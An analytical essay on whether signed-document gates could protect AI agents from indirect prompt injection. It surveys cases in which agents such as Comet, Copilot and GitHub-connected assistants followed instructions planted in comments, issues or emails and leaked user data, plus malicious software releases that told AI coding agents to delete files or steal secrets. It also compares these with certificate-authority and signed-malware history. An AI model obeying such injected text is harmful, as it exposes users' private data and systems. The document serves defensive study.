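Google's scans also found mostly pranks and experiments, according to the company's report as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. But the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the scans covered two to three billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections. Google left social media for a separate study, so its figures exclude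 some of the places where strangers can most easily post text for an agent to read.

### Text that a platform carries

Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, can summarise a web page and act on sites where its user is logged in. In August 2025, the rival browser company Brave showed that a Reddit comment could take control of Comet. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Comet followed instructions in the comment, collected the user's email address and a one-time login code, and posted both where the attacker could read them.

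The security company Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar attack in May 2025 on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub project. A stranger wrote instructions into an issue on one project. When a user asked an agent to look through that project's issues, the agent copied information from the user's private projects into a public one.

EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's files and messages. An outsider could email hostile text to an employee, and if Copilot retrieved that email to answer a later question, the text could make it send out company data. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, points out that the employee didn't have to do anything for the attack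 to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

In all three demonstrations, the text came from a stranger but reached the agent through a service that the user had good reason to trust. If GitHub signed every page of issues, a gate that accepted GitHub's key would admit the hostile issue, because the signature would correctly show that GitHub published the page. If each author signed their own issues instead, the gate would reject the hostile one because the stranger's key would not be on its list.

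Author signatures help only if the operator approves authors individually. A gate that accepted any GitHub account's key would still admit the attacker, and so would the tax office's gate if it approved a large mail provider's key.

A platform could make separate author keys unnecessary by signing a statement of who wrote each text. GitHub records which account filed each issue, so it could sign "this account wrote this text on this date" instead of signing the whole page. The gate could then admit only issues by the project's own developers. This needs only one approved key to give the same result as author signing, but it relies on GitHub to keep attackers out of those developers' accounts.

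The cost of such a rule varies a great deal between the three cases:

- **Email in Copilot.** A company could let Copilot search only messages that its own staff had sent. This would have stopped EchoLeak and left Copilot able to answer many questions about internal business, but none that depended on a customer's email.
- **Issues on GitHub.** Public projects invite bug reports from strangers, so the rule would hide many of the reports that the agent was supposed to read. A developer could read each new issue and sign the acceptable ones, which takes time and fails if the developer overlooks hidden text.
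- **Comments on Reddit.** Strangers write nearly everything there, including the posts. A rule that removed their text would leave Comet with almost nothing to summarise.

Approving a whole platform can let in many injections at once. Third parties had posted 2,124 injections on only 25 platform sites, an average of 85 per site. Injections by site operators averaged 54 per site.

### Hostile software releases

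In the other six cases, the hostile material arrived as software. A gate on retrieved documents would not have examined it, so the relevant check is at installation.

npm signs every package version it distributes, whoever published it. Some publishers also attach a provenance attestation, a signed record of the source code and build system that produced the package.

Neither a marketplace signature nor an attestation would have helped with Amazon Q, a coding assistant that developers install as a code editor extension. Someone got hostile code into the extension's source, and Amazon shipped it to users in July 2025. The code contained a prompt instructing an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a mistake in the code had kept it from running. Microsoft's marketplace signs the extensions it distributes, and this release came from Amazon's own publishing process,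 so its marketplace signature was genuine, and an attestation would have been too.

In August 2025, attackers stole a publishing token, a credential that let them release packages on npm for Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. The malicious versions searched developers' computers for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, partly by giving instructions to AI assistants already installed there. npm would have signed these versions like any others, so checking for its signature would not have stopped them. But a gate that required an attestation naming Nx's own build system would have rejected them, because a publishing token does not let a thief create one.

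In February 2026 an attacker used a stolen token to publish a version of the coding assistant Cline that quietly installed OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent. According to AI CERTs, this affected about 4,000 machines. An attestation requirement would have blocked this version as well. But an operator can impose that requirement only on projects whose genuine releases carry attestations, because otherwise the requirement would block those releases too.

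The hostile Cline release contained code and no instructions for a model, but a prompt injection may have made it possible. Earlier that month, the security researcher Adnan Khan had shown that the title of a GitHub issue could take over the AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports, and that this could expose the project's publishing credentials. If the attacker got the credentials this way, an issue title written by an outsider led to a release under Cline's name with npm's signature on it. A signature check on what that agent read might then have prevented the attack.

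The Trivy case was a more thorough takeover. Trivy is a security scanner made by Aqua, with an editor extension available through the public marketplace Open VSX. Two versions of the extension released in February 2026 contained hostile code. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-28353* describes code in one of them that used the developer's AI coding agent to collect sensitive information and send it out. VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* names Claude, Codex, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and Kiro among the targets.

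According to VPNCentral, the attackers used a stolen token to take over Trivy's GitHub project, which let them push releases to the marketplace. A signature from Aqua's publishing system would therefore have offered little protection. Even an attestation may fail, because an attacker who controls the build can sometimes obtain a genuine one, as happened with the TanStack web development packages.

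An independent developer published the npm package postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery company that was not involved in the package. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the next secretly copied every email to the developer, as the security company Koi reported in September 2025. Key pinning would have accepted the hostile version as a routine update because it came from the same developer. To block it, a gate would have had to require Postmark's own signature, which would have excluded the package from the start. In October 2025, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, noted another fake npm package, which posed as Anthropic's Claude tool.

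A signature check would have been most useful in the last case. Cursor is an AI code editor with its own extension marketplace. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on October 29, 2026, attackers put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the marketplace's cache, the server that holds files ready for download. The copies had the official extension's name and tried to set up permanent remote access to the user's computer. They were available for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that no more than 5,000 users were affected. A researcher quoted in *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) warned that automatic updates could have delivered the fake without users choosing to install anything.

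The attackers never got into Anthropic's release system, so they could not have given their copies a valid Anthropic signature. An editor that required one before installing the extension would have refused them. Neither Cursor nor Rojas reports whether the editor checked any signature. The check would have had to run on the user's computer, because a marketplace that verified the extension only on arrival would have approved the genuine version before the attackers swapped it.

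It also matters whose signature the editor required. The attackers began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. From there they found more credentials and reached some of Cursor's internal services. If the editor had required a signature from Cursor's own marketplace, and the marketplace had kept its signing key on one of those services, the attackers could have signed the fake copies.

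Only three of the six releases (Amazon Q, Nx and Trivy) involved instructions to a model. The other three did their damage through ordinary hostile code, so a model that ignored every injected instruction would not have prevented it.

### How often current models obey

The benefit of a signature gate depends on how often the model would follow injected instructions without it. Leading models now rarely do so in a single attempt. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 percent for robustness against indirect injection, the kind a signature gate deals with. That implies a failure rate of about one in 35. It did better against direct injection, scoring 99.99 percent, or one failure in 10,000.

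Anthropic's models have also improved. According to a June summary of Anthropic's results by Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8, in coding tests with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's injection benchmark.

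Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the document. But Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Results for a single model can vary enormously with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026:

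| Setting | Attempts | Attack success without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | – |
| Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If attempts were independent, each with a 17.8 percent chance, an attacker would pass 78.6 percent after only eight of them:

1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 0.79

In the test it took 200 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder than others, and repeated attempts helped less than the simple formula predicts, but they still more than quadrupled the attacker's success rate. The rate for one attempt understates the danger because an attacker who can post comments or send emails for free can keep trying.

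An outsider without an approved key cannot get past a signature gate by trying repeatedly, because the gate rejects every unsigned comment. If the tax office receives 1,000 hostile emails in a year and its assistant obeys 2.87 percent of them, about 29 attacks succeed. At Fable 5's rate in coding tests, 0.41 percent, about four would succeed. A strict gate would reduce either number to zero, but only by keeping the assistant from reading taxpayers' email at all. These figures are only an illustration, because real attackers may be more or less skilled than the testers, and an email assistant differs from a coding agent.

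The benefit is larger for an operator with a small or old model, such as the ones that made Zscaler's fraudulent payment, than for an operator whose agent runs on a leading model and can do little harm if it makes a mistake.

Low published rates can also reflect tests that have become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the tests could no longer measure improvement. OpenAI responded by training a separate model to search for new attacks. PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, runs *FrontierBreach*, a test that gives models long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and says it knows of no other benchmark that has succeeded against that model.

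## Certificate authorities that vouched for the wrong party

Web browsers have used something like a signature gate since the 1990s. A browser accepts a website's certificate only if it leads back to a certificate authority on an approved list. The web therefore has a long record of what happens when an approved signer fails, but there is no such record yet for agents' signature gates.

### The weakest authority

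A browser normally accepts a certificate for any site from any authority on its list. A Dutch bank may buy its certificates from a careful local company, but the browser would also accept a certificate in the bank's name from a careless authority on another continent. An attacker can therefore target whichever authority is easiest to break into or deceive. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) points out that one bad authority is enough to put everyone at risk. A signature gate has the same weakness if it accepts any approved key on any subject.

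The list can also be longer than its owner realises, because an authority can sign certificates that let other organisations issue certificates. SECOM (2026), a Japanese authority, reported that one of its certificates had caused Chrome to trust several authorities run by another organisation. Chrome's staff had not authorised this, and told SECOM so in August 2026.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that certified websites, issued electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and supplied certificates for Dutch government services. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the intrusion for the security firm Fox-IT and the Dutch interior ministry.

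The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on June 17, 2011, and worked through the office network to the servers that issued certificates, reaching them on July 1. SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge*, an early account of the investigation, describes guessable passwords, unpatched software and servers without anti-virus protection. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a special hardware module, and staff activated them with smartcards. But some keys were active during the intrusion, so the intruder could use the module to sign certificates without copying a key, and did not have to forge a signature as Flame's makers did. The first false certificate dates from July 10.

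DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When it was running again on July 19, 32 days after the break-in and nine days after the first false certificate, it flagged certificates that had no matching record. Staff revoked the ones they found, discovered more over the following week, and called in an outside security firm. By the end of July they believed they had contained the intrusion, but they had missed a certificate valid for every address ending in google.com.

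From August 4, someone used that certificate to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran on a large scale. The attackers probably sent people to an impostor site by planting false entries in the servers that look up web addresses. Many browsers checked the certificate with DigiNotar's server, which reported it as good more than 650,000 times. The server followed the standard practice of the time, which was to report any certificate as good unless it had been revoked. DigiNotar had not revoked this one because it had no record of issuing it.

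The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers never made the request. The attackers could probably read the victims' Gmail and take their passwords. With access to a victim's email, they could also reset passwords on other services.

The attack came to light on August 28, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a Chrome warning. Chrome applied an extra check to Google's own sites, called certificate pinning, which limits the certificates a browser will accept for a particular site. Pinning exposed a false certificate that had been passing the revocation check for more than three weeks. A document gate could similarly limit each key to certain subjects.

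DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate the next day. Investigators identified 531 false certificates in all, and *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor* (Schwartz, 2011) names two intelligence agencies and an anonymity network among those affected. There may have been more false certificates, because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar stored on the same machines. The software might also have been able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one. Nobody could reliably tell the false certificates from the genuine ones, so the genuine ones had to be rejected too. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company on September 3, browser makers did the same, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20.

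If a thief broke into GPO's signing system, the tax office could face the same problem. It would have to stop trusting every notice signed since the break-in, unless someone outside GPO had kept a record of the genuine ones.

### Break-ins, carelessness and broken rules

Most authorities that got into trouble after DigiNotar had not suffered a break-in. Some made careless mistakes, and some repeatedly broke the industry's rules. In the 2026 case of the country registries, the authorities did their checks properly, but attackers deceived them.

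| Case | Kind of failure | Certificates involved | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo, 2011 | Break-in at a partner | 9 | Comodo's own check, almost at once |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Break-in | At least 531 | A repaired internal test, then a Gmail user |
| Symantec, 2017 | Broken rules | "Numerous", according to Google | A post to a public mailing list |
| Entrust, 2024 | Broken rules | Not given in Google's announcement | Years of public incident reports |
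| Fina, 2024–2025 | Carelessness | 12 | Outsiders who saw them in public logs |
| eMudhra, 2025–2026 | Carelessness | None in public logs | An outside researcher |
| Country registries, 2026 | Deceived authorities | 32 | Google, followed by searches of public logs |

The attack on Comodo came three months before the one on DigiNotar. The same person may have carried out both, because Hoogstraaten and colleagues found the Comodo attacker's signature in a script left at DigiNotar. Comodo (2011) reported that the attacker took over one account at a partner company that could order certificates. The names on the certificates included Google, Yahoo and Skype, according to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011). Comodo revoked them on discovery and knows of only one that the attacker definitely received. Its server already listed that certificate as revoked when someone first tested it. DigiNotar's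 attacker had more access, controlling the certificate servers themselves rather than a partner's account, but the speed of discovery also made a great difference to the harm.

A certificate authority's careless mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Fina, a Croatian authority, issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up web addresses for millions of devices. Fina said it had made them for internal tests and entered the wrong address. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not. Cloudflare learned of the certificates in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued, and found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

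eMudhra's mistake was more serious because it exposed the authority's own signing keys. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the company generated eight keys incorrectly in April 2025, and anyone could work out the private keys from the public certificates. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reports that this took less than a second. For 18 months, anyone who spotted the error could have issued a certificate for any website. To prove the keys were exposed, the researcher who reported the error signed a short message with each of the eight.

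Mozilla received the report on October 17, 2026, and blocked the certificates in Firefox within three hours, according to Jackson in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple two days later, and Microsoft the day after that. But much other software does not check for revoked certificates, so the maintainers of Python packages, Node.js, Go, and the download tool curl each had to release an update. Developers often build agents with these tools, so an agent on a server that nobody had updated could have kept trusting the stolen keys after every major browser had stopped.

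According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, although it had known for some time that their security was deficient. Browsers removed Symantec from their lists as a result. Its brands included GeoTrust, which had certified GPO's signing key. Chrome withdrew trust in stages during 2018, and Symantec sold the business to DigiCert.

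Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites Entrust's six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, but does not allege a break-in. Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates in November 2024. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* reports that Chrome also stopped accepting certain certificates issued after July 2025 by Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and NetLock in Hungary. Browsers withdraw trust from an authority about once every 15 months, according to the count in *Another CA Fails the Turing Test?*.

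Attackers can also obtain a false certificate from an authority that follows every rule. Before certifying a web address, an authority checks that the applicant controls it, often by asking for a change to the address's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. In autumn 2026, attackers broke into the registries that run the directories for Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, which let them change the entries for other people's addresses and pass the check. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) reports that the attackers obtained certificates for several Google domains, and that Google has no reason to think the authorities did anything wrong. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* links 32 certificates to the attacks. Mozilla (2017) had suspected the same kind of attack on Togo's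 registry.

### Correct certificates in dishonest hands

In all these cases, someone issued a certificate wrongly or may have done so. Far more often, a criminal holds a correctly issued certificate. A web certificate usually shows only that its holder controls a certain address. Someone who registers an address that looks like a bank's does control it, so the authority has no reason to refuse them a certificate.

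For years, banks and browser makers told people to look for the padlock that marks an encrypted connection, so criminals began getting certificates for their phishing sites. PhishLabs, a security company, found certificates on about 25 percent of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017, 49 percent a year later, and 84 percent in the last quarter of 2020. The share has probably not fallen much since then, because certificates have become easier to get.

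Fraudulent email shows the same pattern. A receiving mail system can use a check called DMARC to verify a signature from the sender's domain and confirm that the domain matches the address the reader sees. This makes it hard to forge mail from the tax agency's address, for example. It doesn't stop mail from a similar-looking domain that a criminal owns or a real account that a criminal has taken over. Darktrace, which sells email security, reported that 70 percent of the phishing emails it detected in 2024 passed DMARC.

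So if the tax office's gate accepted email with any valid domain signature, it would let in most phishing. A short list of approved signers would still keep out a criminal's new domain. But given these numbers, a valid signature is weak evidence of honesty in general, which matters if an operator is tempted to lengthen the list until it covers most of what people send.

Even an approved web address can get a new owner. The Hacker News (2026) describes criminals who buy expired addresses to inherit their visitors and reputation. The security firm Infoblox counted 50,400 expired addresses re-registered every day in the first half of 2026, looking only at endings such as .com. Many of those buyers will be honest, but any of them can get a valid certificate for the old name.

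A gate can avoid this problem by storing the publisher's public key instead of its web address. If a small tax charity lets its address lapse, whoever buys the address doesn't get the charity's private key. Storing keys would also have helped against the registry hijacks, in which the attackers gained control of names but not of the owners' existing keys. However, it makes routine key changes harder, because the operator needs a trustworthy way to learn that a publisher has replaced its key. If the gate accepts whatever new key appears on the publisher's website, it is relying on the web address again.

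### Public logs

After DigiNotar, browser makers and certificate authorities began to record certificates in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. An authority sends each new certificate to several independent logs and receives signed receipts. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with receipts from at least two logs. A domain's owner can watch the logs and report any certificate they did not request.

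A log doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but it makes one hard to use in secret. If browsers had required logging then, they would have refused the DigiNotar intruder's Google certificate unless it was published where Google could see it. In the 2026 hijacks, Google used the logs to find and block certificates for other organisations that the attackers had targeted. In the eMudhra case, the logs contained no certificates issued under the eight keys, which indicates that nobody had used the keys against browsers that require logging but doesn't rule out their use against other software.

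The logs are useful only if somebody reads them. Cloudflare runs one of the logs and sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates, yet it missed Fina's twelve. Its system did not send alerts for IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1, and the company had left alerts off for some of its own domains because there were too many to review. Staff also misfiled the first two reports from outsiders. The discovery was partly luck, because most software that uses 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be logged, and Fina could have left these out of the logs.

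Publishers could copy this system for documents. GPO would send the hash of every notice it signed to a public log, and the tax office's gate would reject any notice without a receipt from the log. A thief who signed a fake notice with GPO's key would have to log it to get it past the gate, and GPO could spot an entry that matched nothing it had published. The office might hold new notices for a day before admitting them, to give GPO time to object. The log would also keep dated records of older notices outside GPO, a kind of record that DigiNotar's investigators lacked.

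This would help against a stolen key, but much less against an insider who could also change GPO's list of publications. It would not help against carried text, because GPO would recognise its volumes of public comments as genuine.

### Shorter lifetimes

The industry has also been shortening how long web certificates are valid. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Some authorities are moving faster. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, planned to start issuing some 45-day ones in May 2026, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

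Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage when revocation fails, but they would have done little to protect DigiNotar's victims. The mass interception in Iran lasted 25 days, so a 47-day certificate could have remained valid for most or all of it. Short lifetimes also don't help against a stolen authority key like eMudhra's, because the thief can keep issuing new certificates until someone blocks the key.

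This repair doesn't suit documents very well. A website can replace its certificate every month because visitors need only the current one, but the tax office may need to check a notice from 2019 long after the signer's certificate has expired. The gate then needs reliable evidence that the signer signed the notice while the certificate was valid. A receipt from a log that someone else runs would be enough, but the signer's own timestamp would not, because a thief could backdate it. With logging in place, publishers could use a new key every few months, and the gate would reject anything new that a thief signed with an expired one.

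### Revoking certificates and removing authorities

When an authority finds that it has issued certificates against the rules, it usually has to revoke them within five days, even if nobody is in danger. In July 2026 the Greek authority HARICA found that some certificates it had issued broke its own written policy. According to HARICA's *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates with id-kp-clientAuth KeyPurposeID against CP/CPS* (2026), they contained a technical field that Chrome's new rules no longer allowed. In *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), CESNET told customers in the Czech Republic to renew their certificates as soon as possible. Some had to renew again after a second violation.

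Such a deadline is hard to meet when customers still replace certificates by hand. Even Microsoft missed it with certificates from its own authority. Microsoft's *Failure to Revoke in 5 Days for 1962829* cites, as a reason for the delay, the likely disruption to customers who were not ready for a mass replacement.

Document gates could improve on the web's certificate checks by accepting only documents that the publisher has a record of signing. DigiNotar's server at first approved every certificate that was not on a list of bad ones. In September 2011, on Fox-IT's advice, the company switched to approving only certificates it knew it had issued, which disabled all the remaining false ones at once, including those that nobody had found. A publisher with a few thousand signed documents could easily keep a list of what it had signed and let gates consult it, provided it stored the list away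 from the signing system.

Removing a signer is also simple, because the tax office can delete a key from its own list in a minute, but doing so puts little pressure on the signer. Browser makers have more power because of their size. A website whose certificate Chrome rejects loses a large share of its visitors, so authorities publish incident reports, submit to audits and log their certificates to stay on browsers' trusted lists. When Symantec and Entrust fell short, Google could set a date for ending its trust in them and leave their customers to switch to other authorities. No organisation has that much power over the publishers whose documents agents read. A large AI company might gain it if its agents refused unlogged documents, and a government could impose similar rules on its own agencies. A single tax office could ask GPO to log its notices, but GPO would lose little by declining.

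Certificate authorities are also easier to replace than publishers. A site that used Entrust could buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere, and its visitors would notice no difference. If the tax office removed GPO from its list, it could not get an official Federal Register from another publisher. It would have to either keep trusting a doubtful signer or leave its assistant without information about new rules.

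By November 2011, DigiNotar had been bankrupt for six weeks and most of its remaining public certificates had been revoked, but not the ones used for tax administration. The Dutch tax authorities added other security measures, judged the remaining risk to be minimal, and kept using the certificates.

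## Malware that carried valid signatures

Software publishers buy signing certificates from many of the same authorities that certify websites. Attackers have been signing malware for more than twenty years. The earliest signed malware in the data for *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) dates from 2003.

In the best-documented cases, attackers stole a publisher's signing key, altered a program just before its publisher signed it, or took over the automated system that publishes releases. A trusted maintainer planted the XZ backdoor without using any of these methods.

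| Case | What the attackers controlled | Who made the signature | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Signing keys of two chip companies | The attackers | An antivirus company |
| Bit9, 2012–2013 | A machine with an old signing key | The attackers | A third party, after more than six months |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The system that builds the software | SolarWinds | A security company, after more than eight months |
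| TanStack, 2026 | The automated release process | The attackers' code, under TanStack's identity | Outside researchers, within about 20 minutes |

All four signatures were valid, and in every case an outsider discovered the attack before the signer did.

### Stuxnet's two stolen keys

The Stuxnet worm copied itself from computer to computer and sabotaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It installed drivers, which run in the most privileged part of Windows and were supposed to be signed by a certified publisher. Stuxnet's makers signed theirs with keys belonging to Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese chip companies. Kim and colleagues think the attackers probably got the keys by breaking into the companies' networks.

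The drivers had nothing to do with either company's products. Windows accepted them anyway because it checked whether a certified publisher had signed each driver, but not whether that publisher had any reason to make it.

The certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on July 16, 2010. The next day, researchers identified a Stuxnet driver with JMicron's signature. Even requiring two companies to sign every driver might not have stopped the attackers, since they had keys from two companies.

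### Bit9's gate and Bit9's own key

Bit9, a security company in Massachusetts, sold a product very similar to a signature gate, but for programs instead of text. Antivirus software tries to recognise bad programs and lets the rest run. Bit9's customers instead listed the software their employees could run, and the product treated everything else as suspect. According to a Reuters report quoted by Security Magazine, Bit9 had about 1,000 customers, including US government agencies and large defence companies.

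KrebsOnSecurity (2013), the news site that broke the story, reported that Bit9's product also trusted Bit9 itself as a publisher by default, so a protected computer would run anything with Bit9's signature.

In the summer of 2012, a group of hackers was trying to get into US defence companies. Doherty, Gegeny and colleagues (2013) reconstructed the attack in *Hidden Lynx*, a study for the security company Symantec. The hackers broke into ten legitimate websites that their targets were likely to visit and used them to infect visitors' computers. Nearly 4,000 machines downloaded malware this way between June 25 and July 18. The hackers used a special program called Naid against a few defence companies.

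At first Naid had no Bit9 signature. The hackers found it hard to get into computers that Bit9 protected, and on July 10 Microsoft fixed the flaw they had been using to infect website visitors. They then targeted Bit9 itself, and by July 13 they had a copy of Naid with Bit9's signature. They resumed the website attacks on July 16 and over the next three days broke into three organisations that used Bit9's product.

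Bit9 had made this easier by leaving some of its own computers unprotected. The hackers entered through a public web server that did not run Bit9's product, using SQL injection, a database attack similar to prompt injection. They then stole login details for an old virtual machine (a simulated computer) that an employee had started in July. It held one of Bit9's signing certificates and its key. Bit9 had not signed anything with that certificate since January 2012, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013). But the certificate did not expire until May 2013, and customers' computers still trusted it.

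The machine was offline from August to December, which may be why Bit9 didn't notice the breach. Someone who was not a customer told the company about it on January 29, 2013. SecurityWeek's *Malware Attack Linked to Bit9 Hack, Researchers Say* reports that Bit9 eventually found the hackers had signed 32 files, many of them scripts. Silicon UK adds that the signed malware got past Bit9's software but other security tools later caught it, so customers who also used a second kind of defence had a chance of finding it.

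According to SecurityWeek, Bit9 had the certificate revoked but also had to change its product to stop trusting it. If the tax office runs several gates, it similarly needs a way to remove a key from all of them quickly.

Bit9's technology chief, Harry Sverdlove, told KrebsOnSecurity that "it was a campaign using us", and that the hackers came after Bit9 because they could not reach its customers directly. This explanation flatters Bit9, but the dates offer some support for it. The hackers already had a working program and would have had little reason to get it signed if the unsigned version had been enough. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Microsoft's fix closed the hackers' route into the computers at almost the same time. Doherty and colleagues also say only that the hackers "may have" realised during the first phase that Bit9 protected the organisations they wanted.

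If Sverdlove is right, the gate stopped a skilled group of outsiders, but they then needed only a few days to get an approved key. The gate is still useful against less skilled or less determined attackers, and even this group used the key against only three of about 1,000 customers.

The tax office could repeat Bit9's mistake when it buys a gate. The supplier needs a trusted key to sign updates to the gate's software. If the gate also accepts documents signed with that key, anyone who steals it can sign documents that will reach the assistant in every office that uses the product. The office should limit the supplier's key to software updates. It should also remove keys that publishers no longer use, because nobody is likely to notice if an attacker starts using one.

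### SolarWinds signed the altered file itself

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that companies and governments use to monitor their computer networks. Orion needs broad access to those networks, which makes it a good place to hide spyware. In 2020, attackers put a backdoor into Orion updates without stealing the company's signing key. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

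SolarWinds first dated the break-in to September 2019, but later found that the attackers had been inside for at least nine months before their first test in October.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By January 2019 | The attackers have access to SolarWinds' systems |
| October 2019 | They test whether they can insert code into Orion |
| February 20, 2020 | They begin inserting the backdoor |
| March 24, 2020 | SolarWinds signs one of the altered files |
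| March–June 2020 | SolarWinds releases the affected versions |
| June 2020 | The attackers remove their tool from SolarWinds' systems |
| December 12, 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack |
| March 8, 2021 | The certificate on the altered files is revoked |

The signature check didn't catch the attack because the attackers altered Orion before it was signed, and a signature reveals only later changes. SolarWinds found that the attackers never changed its stored source code. Their tool altered Orion while the build system was turning that code into the files that customers install, and the company's usual process then signed the result. The signature was therefore valid for the altered file, and customers' computers accepted it. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* confirms that the signature came from SolarWinds' legitimate certificate.

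Customers who tried the update before relying on it would probably have missed the backdoor too. According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks and stayed inactive when it detected certain security tools. Some of the signed tools that Aun and colleagues tested escaped detection in the same way.

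KrebsOnSecurity (2020), citing a company filing, reported that about 33,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version. SolarWinds later said that the 18,000 figure was a count of downloads. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. The company now estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers, or about one in 180 of those who downloaded the update.

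SolarWinds had reason to report a low figure, and it based this one partly on a sample of internet address lookups. But it says that US government estimates agree, and spies have good reason to be selective, since every additional victim might discover them. A signed hostile item can therefore pass thousands of signature checks before anyone notices any harm.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different login details for each, and compares the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection.

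SolarWinds revoked the old certificate 86 days after it learned of the attack. It had used the same certificate to sign many other products, and revoking it would have stopped customers from installing those too. SolarWinds (2021) therefore got new certificates, signed its products again, and asked customers to upgrade before the revocation. N-able's *Digital Certificate Revocation Date Change* (2020) told users of another group of SolarWinds products that the revocation date still had to be postponed. Revocation mainly blocked new installations, so copies already installed might keep running, depending on a customer's security settings.

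A publisher of documents could avoid most of this delay by using separate keys. If GPO signed the Federal Register with one key and its other publications with another, the tax office could reject one key and still accept documents signed with the other.

### TanStack and the limits of provenance

TanStack is a set of free packages for building websites. One of them gets more than 12 million downloads a week. On May 11, 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. Each had a valid provenance attestation, the signed record of where and how a package was built.

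According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, an outsider proposed a change to the project on GitHub, and an automated check ran the outsider's code with too many privileges. That code left tampered files in storage shared with the release system. When the developers accepted unrelated changes, the release system loaded the tampered files, and the hostile code published packages using the system's own temporary credentials rather than a stolen password.

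The hostile versions collected passwords and keys from developers' computers, then used them to infect more packages. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the attack had spread to at least 169 packages by the next day and that the malware persisted in developers' code editors. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attackers reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' systems.

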